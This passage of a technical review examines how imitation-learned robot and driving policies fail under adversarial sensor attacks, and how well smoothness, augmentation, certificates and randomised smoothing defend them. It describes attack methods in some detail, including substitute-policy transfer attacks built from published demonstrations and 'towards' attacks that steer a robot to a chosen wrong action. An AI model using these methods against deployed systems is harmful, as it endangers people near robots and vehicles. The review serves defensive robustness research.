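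*Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the same averaging for language models, where a teacher model sees the answer to a problem and a student model doesn't. The best possible student's training loss equals the conditional mutual information between the teacher's action and the hidden information, given what the student sees. For the swapped junction pictures this is one bit, and it would still be one bit if the penalty for a wrong turn were 0.1 instead of 10. The loss can therefore show that the expert relied on hidden information, but not how much that matters.

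Even a perfect expert can teach a student nothing. *PAST* (2026), also about language models, describes a task in which an answer is a string of T bits and is correct if all the bits are equal. The student chooses each bit at random, so with ten bits it succeeds once in 512 attempts on average. The teacher knows a random bit that is hidden from the student and recommends that bit at every position, so it would always succeed by following its own advice. Averaged over the hidden bit, the advice at each position is half 0 and half 1. This matches what the student already does, so training changes nothing, although the student could succeed every time by writing only zeros. The teacher in this example only advises on strings that the student has written. Finished strings written by the teacher would at least have shown the student that the bits repeat.

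That construction is deliberately extreme. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) tested learners that had less information than the expert, and they did better when the expert kept labelling new situations than when they had only recordings. Methods that close the gap also use something besides the recordings. Weihs and colleagues have the learner imitate the expert only where it could reproduce the expert's action from its own observations, and learn from rewards elsewhere. They also found that learners did better with experts whose view was closer to their own. The method in *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) combines the demonstrations with a simulator and an initial guess about the reward, and reduces to ordinary imitation when there is no gap.

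### When the expert's behaviour carries over

Etesami and Geiger worked out conditions for copying an expert when the sensors differ. In their turn-signal example, if a learner can't detect the signal either and just copies how often the expert sped up and slowed down in the recordings, it does both at random and will sometimes accelerate into a lane change.

If the learner's sensors match the expert's, the expert's policy is the right one to copy, even if the recordings came from different sensors. The difficulty is recovering that policy, which for discrete observations means solving linear equations that link what the expert saw to what the recordings show. The solution is unique if the recordings distinguish as many cases as the expert did and the equations are independent. Otherwise, more than one policy fits the data.

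Clean demonstrations followed by a disturbed sensor are another of their cases, where the recording matches the expert's view but the learner's sensor differs. They prove that the learner can reproduce the expert's behaviour if its own reading determines the clean reading. A known, constant bias meets this condition because the learner can subtract it. Their error bound also vanishes under a weaker condition, which is enough in practice: for every observation the learner may receive, the expert acted the same way in all the true states that could have produced it. The junction violates both conditions. The bound also assumes that the learner's sensor has known, fixed characteristics, which a sensor under adversarial control lacks. The weaker condition still covers an adversary because it applies to each possible observation separately.

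Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, assume that the best action in a state is also the best action everywhere within a distance ε of it, and argue that this is true of most states in complex tasks. Under this assumption, an attack within that distance never changes what the optimal policy does, so the best clean policy is also the best policy under attack. If the expert is optimal, its behaviour is then the right target for imitation.

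The assumption can't hold everywhere in a connected state space unless the same action is best throughout. If "left" is best in some states and "right" in others, the states within ε of the border between them are exceptions. Li and colleagues accept this and prove that the exceptions lie close to states where two actions tie or where the values jump. They estimate the volume of these exceptions at around ε^d, where d is the number of dimensions. That fits isolated points, but a border between two regions is a surface, and the layer around it is about 2ε thick, so its volume shrinks only in proportion to ε. Volume is also a poor guide to risk, because a junction may occupy a tiny part of the state space even though every trip passes through it. A follow-up, *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025), replaces the assumption with a modified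 state-adversarial MDP that removes the influence of the exceptional states. It argues that the difference is negligible in complex environments, but the difference is critical at the junction.

A better reason for optimism is that mistakes near a border often lose little value. Suppose that the value of each action changes by at most K per unit of distance between states. If an observation error of at most ε makes the optimal policy choose the wrong action, that choice loses at most 2Kε, because the action was the best one for a state no more than ε away. For example, a driver near the border between passing a cone on the left and passing it on the right usually loses little by choosing the wrong side, because both routes are about equally good. But at the junction K is enormous, because the same turn earns 1 or −10 in two situations that look nearly identical.

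A correct target doesn't ensure that the learner reaches it. Li and colleagues give an example in which a learned value function has an arbitrarily small average error and leads to a suboptimal action in only a tiny share of states, yet almost every state has one of these bad states within ε. The bad states form small pockets scattered through the whole space, so the adversary only has to report a state in the nearest pocket. The result concerns agents trained on rewards, but a cloned policy with a low average error can have similar pockets. In the example, keeping the largest error small, rather than the average, rules out these pockets.

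### What to check

Before relying on the expert's actions under attack, one can search the recordings for pairs of observations that are less than 2ε apart but have clearly different actions. The search has to use the distance that defines the attacker's budget, because a change that is small when averaged over all pixels can turn one real scene into another. In the Freeway experiment by Kaplowitz and colleagues, two starting screens were 486.7 units apart in Euclidean distance, within a budget of 500. Spread evenly over the screen, that budget is only about 2.7 grey levels per pixel. But the two screens show the same road, and an attacker who may change pixels unevenly can concentrate the change on the parts that differ.

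If the search finds such a pair, the next step is to estimate how much harm the wrong action would do and check whether a safe alternative exists. This requires a simulator, a reward function or someone who knows the task. Earlier observations may also rule out one of the two states. If the search finds no such pair, that result applies only to the states the expert visited. A learner under attack will reach other states, so the search should also include states from a simulator or from the learner's own runs.

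For images that match no real scene, the only direct test is to show them to the expert and see whether the expert's action changes. A human operator should see exactly what the learner would receive, with no direct view of the workspace. The learner then needs its own test against an adaptive adversary, because the trained network may react to a disturbance that the expert ignores.

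## Measured failures of cloned robot policies

Most tests of cloned policies under attack use simulated robot arms, where a failed grasp does no damage and researchers can repeat a task hundreds of times. The broadest comparison of cloning methods has two versions. Patil, Kalra and colleagues (2025) published the first as *How vulnerable is my policy?*, and Kalra and colleagues published a later one with the soda-can experiment. The later version drops one task and changes some results considerably, so it matters which version a figure comes from.

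### Five methods and four tasks

The study covers five kinds of behavioural cloning. Plain cloning outputs a single action and trains on the squared error. Diffusion Policy is the noise-removal method from the soda-can experiment. LSTM-GMM adds a memory of earlier observations and outputs a mixture of bell curves over actions, so it can represent several ways of doing the same thing. Implicit behavioural cloning learns to score pairs of observations and actions. To choose an action, it samples many candidates at random and narrows them to the one with the best score. VQ-BeT converts actions into discrete codes and trains a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict them.

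In Lift, the easiest task, the arm picks up a 4-centimetre cube. Can uses a soda can, and in Square the arm must fit a square nut over a vertical rod. In Push-T, which appears only in the first version, the robot pushes a T-shaped block to a fixed target position.

The attacker knows the policy's weights and can alter the camera images, but can't change the weights, the training data or the robot's commands. Patil and colleagues consider this access realistic because researchers increasingly publish the weights of robot policies. For three of the five methods, they attacked weights that other researchers had published. The attack budget ε is 16/256 of the pixel range. The standard evaluation consists of 150 runs, with 50 random starting positions for each of three random seeds.

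### Random noise and computed patterns

The table shows results from the first version. Each cell lists success rates, in percent, under random noise, under a fixed pattern computed for that policy, and under the most damaging pattern computed for any of the other four policies. For Push-T, the numbers are average scores out of 100.

| Method | Lift | Can | Square | Push-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
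| Plain cloning | 96 / 0 / 82 | 62 / 0 / 2 | 42 / 0 / 0 | 60 / 10 / 14 |
| LSTM-GMM | 84 / 0 / 0 | 94 / 0 / 24 | 36 / 0 / 0 | 61 / 9 / 8 |
| Implicit cloning | 80 / 64 / 72 | – | – | 64 / 14 / 24 |
| Diffusion Policy | 100 / 0 / 100 | 100 / 0 / 42 | 98 / 0 / 94 | 82 / 14 / 61 |
| VQ-BeT | 98 / 0 / 94 | 96 / 4 / 68 | 64 / 0 / 32 | 55 / 8 / 17 |

Implicit cloning almost never succeeded at Can or Square even without an attack, so its results there mean nothing.

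On the Lift task, plain cloning succeeded in 96 percent of runs with random noise and Diffusion Policy in all of them, but a pattern made for each policy reduced both success rates to zero. The noise was at least as large as the patterns. Its standard deviation was ε, the most the attacker could change any pixel, so roughly a third of the random changes would exceed that limit. With the limit cut to a quarter, 4/256, fixed patterns still caused a substantial loss for VQ-BeT, LSTM-GMM and Diffusion Policy.

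Small differences in the table deserve little weight. Every success rate in the study's method-transfer tables is a multiple of 2 percent, which suggests 50 runs per entry rather than 150. With 50 runs, chance can move a rate near 50 percent by about 14 points in either direction. The first version also has inconsistent results. Implicit cloning scores 14 on Push-T under its own pattern in one comparison and 63 in another that appears to measure the same thing. LSTM-GMM's success rate on Lift under random noise falls from 84 to 41 percent between versions. The collapse under tailored patterns is far too large for such variation to explain, but any ranking of the methods is much less certain.

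### Transfer between policies, tasks and image encoders

An attacker without the weights can train a substitute policy, compute a pattern for it and try that pattern on the real target. The third number in each cell shows how well this might work. On Push-T, it often works almost as well as an attack that uses the target's weights. For example, LSTM-GMM scores 8 under the most damaging pattern computed for another policy and 9 under the pattern computed for LSTM-GMM itself.

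Adversarial patterns often transfer between methods in only one direction. On Square, the pattern made for Diffusion Policy cuts the success rate of plain cloning and LSTM-GMM to zero and that of VQ-BeT to 32 percent, while no pattern made for another method brings Diffusion Policy below 94 percent. On Can, however, the patterns made for plain cloning and VQ-BeT each cut Diffusion Policy's success rate to 42 percent.

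Patil and colleagues suggest that the networks learn overlapping visual features even though they turn them into actions in different ways. All the standard policies in their study process images with a ResNet-18 encoder, although each method trains its own copy. *Test-time Adversarial Takeover* (2026), a study of attacks on diffusion policies, argues more broadly that a weakness in this visual pathway can carry over to other robots and other ways of generating actions, because many robot policies, including large pretrained ones, base their actions on images. The transfer results are consistent with this, but shared visual features don't explain why transfer is so lopsided.

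To test whether the encoder matters, patterns computed for policies with ResNet-18 were applied to policies trained with the larger ResNet-50. On Lift, plain cloning fell from 100 to 75 percent and LSTM-GMM from 100 to 25, while Diffusion Policy and VQ-BeT were practically unaffected. On Can, Diffusion Policy fell from 87.5 to 30 percent, but VQ-BeT stayed at 70. Replacing the encoder therefore protects some policies on some tasks, with no obvious way to predict which.

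Patterns can also carry over to a new task. A pattern computed on Lift reduced success on Can by 50 percent for plain cloning, 45 percent for Diffusion Policy and 40 percent for LSTM-GMM, relative to their rates without an attack, but had no effect on VQ-BeT. On Square, the same patterns reduced success by 39 percent for LSTM-GMM and 7 percent for Diffusion Policy. Plain cloning's success rose by 40 percent, which the researchers attribute to chance or to small disturbances that help free a stuck arm. Given the other uncertainties, it's safer to conclude that patterns can transfer between tasks than to rely on any of these percentages.

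### Task difficulty and the action horizon

Harder tasks leave less room for a wrong movement. A gripper that closes a centimetre off-centre may still lift a cube, but a nut that is a centimetre out of place won't go over its rod. Replacing random noise with the pattern made for Diffusion Policy lowers VQ-BeT's success rate from 98 to 94 percent on Lift, from 96 to 70 percent on Can and from 64 to 32 percent on Square. The image disturbance has the same size limit in all three tasks.

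Diffusion Policy loses more than half its success on Can to borrowed patterns but almost none on Square, which is harder, so task difficulty doesn't fully explain the losses. To lower success, a pattern has to cause an error that matters for the particular task, and a borrowed pattern may not.

The number of actions a robot executes between camera readings also affects its robustness. Diffusion Policy normally predicts 16 actions, and the robot executes 8 of them before the next reading. Patil and colleagues kept the prediction at 16, varied the number executed on Lift, and found that executing more actions made the policy more robust to a fixed pattern. They suggest that the policy receives fewer altered images and so has fewer chances to compound its errors. Another possible reason, from the theory of action chunking, is that a stable arm controller can reduce a deviation while the robot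 executes a chunk.

The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. The paper's summary credits the prediction horizon, but the experiment changes how often the robot looks, not how far ahead the network predicts. The pattern was also fixed, so the result doesn't show how much an adaptive adversary could achieve by tailoring one altered image to a whole chunk of actions. A robot that executes too many actions without looking also reacts late to its own mistakes, so the interval between looks can't grow indefinitely.

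### Are diffusion and implicit policies more robust?

The first version concludes that Diffusion Policy is the most robust method tested and that implicit cloning also does better than the methods that output actions directly. One proposed reason is that both choose their actions with some randomness. Randomness could make a policy harder to fool, or it could just make a good attack harder to compute. The pixel changes an attacker calculates depend on the random numbers drawn, so a change that looks harmful for one draw may do nothing for the next. An attacker can get around this by averaging over many draws.

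Chen, Xue and Chen (2024) had already dealt with this difficulty in *Diffusion Policy Attacker*, to their knowledge the first attack study on diffusion policies. They found that tracing a pixel's effect through the whole chain of noise-removal steps took a lot of computation and worked poorly, so they disturbed the network's predictions at single steps, drawing the steps and noise at random. They tested other researchers' published policies on six manipulation tasks, with 50 runs per condition. The table gives success rates in percent for the transformer version of Diffusion Policy, trained on recordings by skilled operators. "Away" attacks push the policy away from a good action, and "towards" attacks steer it to a chosen wrong one.

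| Task | No attack | Random noise | Fixed pattern, away / towards | New pattern per image, away / towards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 100 | 100 | 80 / 94 | 62 / 2 |
| Can | 92 | 88 | 10 / 8 | 2 / 0 |
| Square | 92 | 82 | 4 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

In Chen and colleagues' tests on Lift, the policy still succeeded at least 62 percent of the time when attacks pushed it away from good actions, but only 2 percent of the time when it was steered towards a chosen wrong action. Testing only the first kind of attack would have made the policy seem fairly safe. The success rate measured under any one attack is only an upper limit on the policy's success against the strongest adversary within the budget.

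The comparison of cloning methods has the same weakness. Patil and colleagues tested randomised smoothing, a defence that averages the policy's outputs over noisy copies of the image, and also reported how each undefended policy performs when the attacker computes a new pattern for every image. On Lift, plain cloning, which has no randomness, keeps a success rate of 48 percent, compared with 25 percent for Diffusion Policy, 21 for implicit cloning, 8 for VQ-BeT and zero for LSTM-GMM. On Push-T the order changes, with implicit cloning at 38 percent, Diffusion Policy at 23 and plain cloning at 8.

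These per-image attacks cannot have been close to the strongest possible. In the same paper, fixed patterns reduced the success rates of both plain cloning and Diffusion Policy to zero on Lift, and a per-image attacker could have reused those patterns. Randomness can't be the only reason the per-image attacks did worse, since they also did worse against plain cloning. An adversary trained to plan over the whole episode would be a stricter test.

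Published figures for Diffusion Policy on Lift under a fixed pattern are zero in the first version, 47 percent in the later one, and 80 to 94 percent in the older study. The older figures come from a transformer, while the first version's policy uses a convolutional network, and the patterns were computed differently. The range reflects differences in the attacks and set-ups more than how robust diffusion is in general.

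The methods also differ in ways unrelated to randomness. In Lift, Can and Square, Diffusion Policy commands absolute positions, while the other policies command movements relative to the current position. After a wrong absolute command, the next correct one brings the arm back, whereas errors in relative commands add up unless the policy corrects them. Diffusion Policy also receives new camera images only once every eight actions. A fair test of random sampling would hold the command type and the number of actions between images constant.

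Diffusion Policy tolerates random noise well and often resists patterns made for other methods. This helps against an attacker who doesn't know which method the robot uses. But its random sampling gave no reliable protection against a pattern computed for the policy itself. In the soda-can experiment, the robot drew new random numbers in each of 150 runs and failed every time, so the pattern must work for almost any draw.

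### Published demonstrations as an aid to attackers

The transfer experiments raise a concern about publishing training data. The same recordings that help other researchers train policies can help an attacker build a substitute for a robot whose software is secret. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*. The controllers they attacked had learned from rewards under safety constraints rather than by imitation, so the results are only indirect evidence about cloned policies.

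The attacker had 20 recorded episodes of safe behaviour and a simulator of the task, but could not see the target's weights or query it. The attacker used the recordings and simulator to build a substitute controller, a model that predicts the next observation, and a score for how much a situation differs from the recorded safe behaviour. During deployment, the attacker used all three to choose small changes to the target's observations, to push it into situations that the safe expert had avoided.

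The attack caused many more safety violations in four simulated tasks with cars and drones and in one driving simulation. One car that had to stay in a corridor and below a speed limit broke these rules in an average of 0.1 of 300 steps without an attack and about 257 at the largest attack budget. In the driving simulation, the average number of speeding steps rose from 0.01 to 11.9, but the reward for driving fell only from 256.5 to 246.7, so an operator who monitored only task performance would hardly have noticed. The attack did more harm than random noise in 12 of 15 combinations of task and budget. Random noise did at least as much harm in the other three, so the recordings didn't always help the attack.

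An attacker can use recordings of a different controller that has learned the same task. In 33 comparisons by Fan and colleagues, the median violation cost with such recordings was 1.03 times the violation cost with the target's own. Keeping a deployed robot's logs secret therefore gives limited protection if somebody else has published good demonstrations of the task. A cloned policy might be even easier to attack, because an attacker could train a close copy of it on the same data, but this study didn't test that.

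The researchers then attacked controllers that had received extra training against disturbances. On one car task, training against attacks or noise cut violations under random disturbances from 48 per episode to between 0.1 and 15. Under the demonstration-based attack, the same controllers still had 65 to 72 violations, compared with 97 for the ordinary controller, so the noise test again made them look more robust than they were. Training that penalises changes in the action when the observation shifts slightly worked better. The best version had 0.8 violations on this task, 9.9 on one drone task and none on a second. On the second drone task, however, controllers trained this way earned less reward without an attack, for example 553 instead of 1,137. The researchers tested only one controller per defence and task.

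Driving more slowly also reduced violations in the corridor task. The slower controllers had none at the two smaller budgets and 29 to 68 at the largest, compared with 257 for the ordinary controller. They drove further below the speed limit, so a wrong action was less likely to push them over it.

Adding noise to the demonstrations before publishing them was a poor defence. Fan and colleagues disturbed the recorded observations or actions, or replaced a quarter or half of the episodes with random behaviour. On one drone task, this weakened the attack in 14 of 15 cases but also made the recordings much less useful to honest researchers. The return of a policy trained to imitate the noisy recordings fell from 740 to between −6 and 387. On another drone task, the attack did anywhere from a sixth to 25 times as much harm as it had with clean data. That baseline was low, since the attack with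 clean data had done less damage than random noise at the two smaller budgets.

### Driving data and physical robots

*Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compares three driving models trained on recorded data from real intersections: plain behavioural cloning, a transformer that represents each object in the scene separately, and a GAIL-style learner. It applies gradient-based disturbances to their inputs in daytime and night-time scenes. The evaluation is open-loop, so the models predict how a vehicle should move but don't control one. If a disturbed prediction points towards the kerb, the next input still shows the vehicle's recorded position. The test can therefore measure how sensitive the models are to altered inputs, but not whether their errors would compound into a crash.

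On a physical robot arm, the camera often moves with the gripper, so a flat printed patch is harder to use because it shrinks and distorts as the viewing angle changes. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Patch*, therefore designed the surface texture of a whole object, a mustard bottle, to attract an arm that was supposed to reach for a soup can. They report that the method also works in the real world and on policies whose weights the attacker doesn't know. Their policy had learned from rewards, so the results don't show how often the same object would mislead a cloned policy.

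Fan and colleagues also ran their attack on a small wheeled robot on an indoor track, again with a reward-trained controller. They altered the compressed version of the camera image inside the software rather than the camera's view, as an attacker who had broken into the perception system could. The robot left the track in 17 of 19 segments when the attack relied on recordings, and in 5 of 5 when the attacker also had the controller's weights. It stayed on the track in all 5 segments with random disturbances within the same budget and in all 20 with no disturbance. The samples are small, and the researchers didn't alternate attacked and ordinary runs, but each session ended with an ordinary run that stayed on the track.

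## Making the policy smoother with only the recorded data

Sometimes a policy has to cope with disturbed sensors, but only an old set of recordings is available to train it. The operators have moved on and there is no simulator of the task, so nobody can ask the expert about a new state or test the policy before deployment.

The remaining methods all try to make the policy's action change less when its input changes slightly. They lower the policy's Lipschitz constant L, or at least its sensitivity near the recorded states. They also treat the expert's action as the right target under attack, so they can't find an action the expert never needed, such as stopping at the junction with two look-alike states.

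### Altered observations with the recorded actions

The simplest method, data augmentation, adds a random disturbance δ to each recorded observation and keeps the recorded action as the correct answer. Training then minimises

E ‖π(s + δ) − a‖²

Block, Jadbabaie and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Guarantees for Generative Behavior Cloning*, describe the practice as so common that it amounts to folklore. To see its effect, take a single sensor reading, a single action, and small noise with mean zero and variance σ². If the policy already fits the clean data well, the loss is approximately

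(π(s) − a)² + σ²π′(s)²

where π′(s) is the slope of the policy at s. The second term penalises a steep policy, which ordinary cloning doesn't do.

The lane-keeping car, which steers with a = −k(x + δ), shows both the benefit and the cost. Clean recordings hardly distinguished the safe k = 0.5 from the dangerous k = 1.8. Let k* be the expert's correction and X the mean squared offset in the recordings. With added noise of variance σ², the best fit is

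k = k*X/(X + σ²)

If a typical recorded offset is half a centimetre and the noise is uniform between −10 and 10 centimetres, k is only 0.7 percent of k*. Such a small k removes the dangerous overcorrection, but it also removes most of the steering. With k* = 0.5, the learner takes about 190 steps to halve a real offset that the expert halves in one. A crosswind that moves the car 1 millimetre per step would leave the expert 2 millimetres from the centre and the learner 27 centimetres from it.

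The learned k is a correct fit to the altered data. Nearly every large reading in training came from a car close to the centre, so the learner treats large readings as sensor noise. A car that is 10 centimetres off centre produces the same reading and needs a correction, but no recording contains that case. Noise of at most 1 centimetre would leave k at 43 percent of k*, so the choice of noise has to account for the natural variation in the recordings.

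Worst-case augmentation searches for the most harmful disturbance instead of drawing one at random. For each recorded state s, training looks for the observation in B(s) that makes the policy's action most wrong, usually by following the gradient, and then corrects the policy on it. For the car, the largest error at offset x is |k* − k||x| + kε. When every recorded offset is smaller than ε, this error is lowest at k = 0, so the learner ignores its sensor completely. An attacker this strong can make any recorded position look like any other. Camera images usually differ from one another by far more than an attacker may change them, so a policy trained on them is less likely to ignore its input entirely.

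Both kinds of augmentation cover only observations near the recorded states. With recorded offsets of up to 1 centimetre and altered readings up to 10 centimetres away, training includes no readings beyond 11 centimetres. A car with k = 1.8 is 18 centimetres off after the first false reading, and from then on even a correct reading is outside the training data. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues analysed recordings with physically disturbed movements. Such recordings cover new states, but editing the observations alone cannot produce them afterwards.

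### Penalising local changes in the action

A related method, SR2L, compares the policy's action on an altered observation with its own action on the clean one. Qianli Shen and colleagues proposed it in 2020 for agents trained on rewards. Wu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization*, adapted it to cloning by adding this term to the usual loss:

λ · E max ‖π(ŝ) − π(s)‖, with the maximum over ŝ in B(s)

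The weight λ sets the trade-off between smoothness and accuracy. The penalty needs no recorded action, so one could also apply it to unlabeled camera footage. However, it only makes the policy consistent, so if the action at s is wrong, the penalty encourages the same wrong action at states near s. Smoothness penalties also appear in methods based on GAIL, and adversarial fine-tuning of large robot models uses a similar worst-case search.

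In the version that Wu and colleagues tested, a second network proposes the altered observations. It takes five training steps for every step of the policy, and λ is 0.1. The penalty doesn't account for alterations that this network fails to find, so SR2L gives no robustness certificate. Wu and colleagues also warn that training the two networks against each other may make the main training diverge.

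### A limit on the whole network

Wu and colleagues propose limiting L everywhere instead of searching for bad alterations one at a time. Each layer of a standard network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights W, then applies a simple function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. ReLU never enlarges the difference between two inputs, so how much a layer can enlarge it depends on W. If we measure differences by their largest component, a layer can enlarge them by at most a factor of ‖W‖∞, the largest sum of absolute weights in any row of W. Multiplying these factors for all layers gives an upper bound on L for the whole network.

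To control the product, each layer i gets an extra trainable number cᵢ, and the network uses the rescaled weights

Ŵᵢ = Wᵢ · softplus(cᵢ)/‖Wᵢ‖∞, where softplus(c) = ln(1 + eᶜ)

The softplus function is always positive, so no layer can shrink to zero. The rescaled layer has a limit of exactly softplus(cᵢ). Training adds the penalty

λ · max(∏ᵢ softplus(cᵢ) − L_target, 0)

to the cloning loss, with λ = 0.001. Once the product falls to the target, the penalty is zero and the network is free to fit the data. Since this is a penalty and not a hard constraint, the product can end up above the target, and a certificate should use the final product.

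The bound can be far above the true sensitivity. A two-layer network that computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) returns x, so its Lipschitz constant is 1, but the product of its layer limits is 2. A deeper network that repeats this stage ten times still returns x, but the product is 1,024. Wu and colleagues accept the loose bound because finding the exact constant takes a lot of computation.

### From a smooth policy to a certificate

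The certificate limits the return that any adversary within the budget can take away. Its derivation for stochastic policies starts from a standard identity for the difference between two policies' returns. For a policy π and the same policy under attack,

V_π(s) − V_π∘ν(s) = 1/(1 − γ) · E Σₐ [π(a | s) − π(a | ν(s))] Q(s, a)

E is the average over the states that the unattacked policy visits, weighting later visits less. Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and remaining under attack afterwards.

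The expression in brackets is the change in action probabilities caused by the false observation. As before, let D be the largest such change in total variation distance, which means that the adversary can move at most a share D of the probability from good actions to bad ones. If rewards lie between 0 and Rmax, Q lies between 0 and Rmax/(1 − γ), so the sum is at most D·Rmax/(1 − γ). For a policy with Lipschitz constant L, D is at most Lε. Together these steps give

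lost return ≤ Rmax·L·ε/(1 − γ)²

One factor of 1/(1 − γ) reflects how many decisions the adversary can influence, and the other reflects how much a single bad decision can reduce the return. The printed proof drops a factor of two when it replaces a sum of absolute differences with the total variation distance, but the result still holds because the rewards are never negative.

With Rmax = 1, γ = 0.99, L = 1 and ε = 0.03, the bound is 300. The largest possible return is 100, so the bound is uninformative. It becomes informative only when Lε is below 1 − γ, which here requires L < 1/3.

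Part of the problem is that the bound keeps counting damage after there is nothing left to lose. The argument about the first mistake, which led to the quadratic bound for cloning, gives a tighter limit. Pair an attacked run with an unattacked run so that they meet the same chance events and choose the same actions as often as possible. At each step they part with probability at most D, and after that the attacked run loses at most all its remaining reward. The loss is then at most

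Rmax·D/[(1 − γ)(1 − γ + γD)]

For D = 0.03, this is about 76. A policy that would earn 100 without an attack therefore still earns at least 24 under one, which is a weak but nontrivial guarantee.

The networks that Wu and colleagues tested are much less smooth than these examples. On CartPole, where a cart balances a pole by moving left or right, the network's target constant was 10. Converting the network's output into probabilities for two actions doubles the proven constant to 20. At the tested budget of 0.1, Lε is therefore 2. Since a total variation distance can never exceed 1, this bound is uninformative, and the certificate can't show whether the limit helped the policy in practice.

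Deterministic policies need another version, because the total variation distance between two different actions is always 1, even if they are steering angles a hair apart. Wu and colleagues measure the distance between the actions themselves and assume that rewards and transition probabilities change smoothly with the action. The bound is then αLε, with

α = 1/(1 − γ) · [L_R + γ·Rmax·L_P/(1 − γ)]

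where L_R and L_P are the Lipschitz constants of the rewards and the transitions. If both are 1, α is 10,000 and the numbers above again give 300. A more serious difficulty is that this version still measures changes in the transitions by total variation distance. In a deterministic simulator, two slightly different actions lead to two different next states, and the distance between those outcomes is 1 however close the states are. No finite L_P exists in that case. The three walking robots in the experiments run in a deterministic simulator, so the certificate for deterministic policies doesn't cover them.

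### Tests on four simulated tasks

The experiments are therefore better evidence for the method than the certificate is. Wu and colleagues trained experts on rewards, recorded 100 runs of each, and trained every cloning method four times with different random seeds. They then disturbed the state readings in three ways: with random noise, with alterations from a network designed to change the action as much as possible, and with Robust Sarsa, an attack that learns which actions lead to low returns. The table gives the average reward under the most damaging disturbance. The number after ± is the standard deviation over 300 test episodes.

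| Task | Budget ε | Plain cloning | SR2L | Lipschitz limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.03 | 889 ± 496 | 873 ± 462 | 1130 ± 690 |
| Walker2D | 0.03 | 1394 ± 1551 | 1379 ± 1606 | 2200 ± 1689 |
| Humanoid | 0.05 | 1188 ± 1417 | 1047 ± 1155 | 1313 ± 1443 |
| CartPole | 0.1 | 186 ± 7 | 177 ± 25 | 207 ± 14 |

Without a disturbance, plain cloning earned rewards of 3340 on Hopper, 4378 on Walker2D, 5399 on Humanoid and 483 on CartPole. So the attacks removed between half and three quarters of the reward even with the Lipschitz limit.

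If all 300 episodes were independent, the improvement would be about five standard errors on Hopper, six on Walker2D and more than twenty on CartPole, but only about one on Humanoid. They aren't independent, because episodes run with the same trained policy share its strengths and flaws. There are only four policies per method from which to judge whether a new training run would show the same benefit. If the limit had no effect, all four limited policies would still beat all four plain ones in one experiment out of 70. The published averages and standard deviations don't show whether that happened. The limited policies did better on average on all four tasks, which would happen by chance one time in 16. These results are encouraging for Hopper and Walker2D, where the gains are large, but they don't settle whether the limit helps on Humanoid.

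The attacks also varied in strength. On Hopper, the plain policy earned 1949 under Robust Sarsa, more than the 1656 it earned under random noise, so Robust Sarsa can't have been close to the strongest attack. On CartPole, the limit raised the reward from 195 to 301 against the action-changing network but only from 186 to 207 against Robust Sarsa. Testing with the action-changing network alone would have made the defence look much better.

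The definition of the attack budget mattered even more. In the table's results, the attacker can add an error of up to ε to every reading at once. Walker2D has 17 readings, so an error of 0.03 in each has a Euclidean length of about 0.12. When Wu and colleagues limited the Euclidean length to 0.03, the plain policy earned 4416 under the same type of attack, so there was no loss to repair.

SR2L scored slightly below plain cloning on all four tasks. This is weak evidence against smoothness penalties in general, because SR2L used the same penalty weight on every task, while the target for the Lipschitz limit varied by task (40 on Hopper and Walker2D, 5 on Humanoid and 10 on CartPole). A penalty of this kind did best in tests by Fan and colleagues, but those controllers were trained with rewards.

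### Where the expert changes its action sharply

A smooth policy can't follow an expert who switches abruptly between actions. Suppose a robot is approaching an obstacle and the expert steers fully left (−1) if the robot is left of centre and fully right (+1) if it's right of centre. A policy with Lipschitz constant L needs a band of width 2/L to get from −1 to +1. With positions in metres, the band is 5 centimetres wide for L = 40 and 40 centimetres wide for L = 5. The policy steers less than the expert inside this band, and in the middle it drives straight at the obstacle.

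A useful certificate would require an even wider band. To guarantee a loss of at most 10 out of 100 with γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.03, L would have to be about 0.033 under the formula for stochastic policies. States where the policy always goes left would then have to be at least 30 units from states where it always goes right.

Wu and colleagues call the resulting failure to match the expert an interpolation error. The total shortfall under attack is this error plus the loss that the certificate covers. A policy that always takes the same action has a perfect certificate but may be useless. In their tests, the drop in reward without an attack was small on three tasks. On Humanoid, which had the strictest target, that reward fell from 5399 to 5013 and its standard deviation rose from 637 to 1409, so some runs probably did very badly.

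Someone who has only recordings must choose the limit without such tests, and Wu and colleagues give no rule for this. The recordings do provide a minimum. If two recorded states lie a distance d apart and the expert's actions differ by b, any policy that reproduces both actions has an L of at least b/d. When the limit is too strict, the clean error on held-out recordings starts to rise. A gradient search on the same recordings shows how far an attacker can move the action. None of these measurements shows how much a given error affects performance on the task. A small rise in average error may come from a few states near the obstacle, where steering matters most.

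### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing is applied at run time and leaves the trained policy unchanged. It makes many copies of the current observation, adds independent Gaussian noise to each, runs the policy on all of them and averages the actions. A small shift in the observation hardly changes the distribution of noisy copies, so it hardly changes the average action. If every action lies between −1 and 1 and the noise has standard deviation σ, an attack of Euclidean length d can change the exact average over the noise by at most about 0.8d/σ. Wu and colleagues note that Kumar and colleagues (2021) derived a related guarantee for the total reward of a smoothed agent.

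These guarantees are weak for camera images. The robot arms in the comparison of cloning methods used two colour cameras, each with 84 × 84 pixels, or 42,336 numbers per observation. An attack that changes each number by 0.0625 has a Euclidean length of almost 13. Proving that the average action moves by less than 1, half its range, would require a σ of about 10. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so noise of that size would make the image unrecognisable. Smoothing with much less noise may still help, but the evidence would have to come from tests rather than a proof.

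Patil and colleagues tested smoothing against attacks that computed a new alteration for every image. Smoothing raised Diffusion Policy's success rate on Lift from 25 to 98 percent, but raised its average score on Push-T only from 23 to 24 out of 100.

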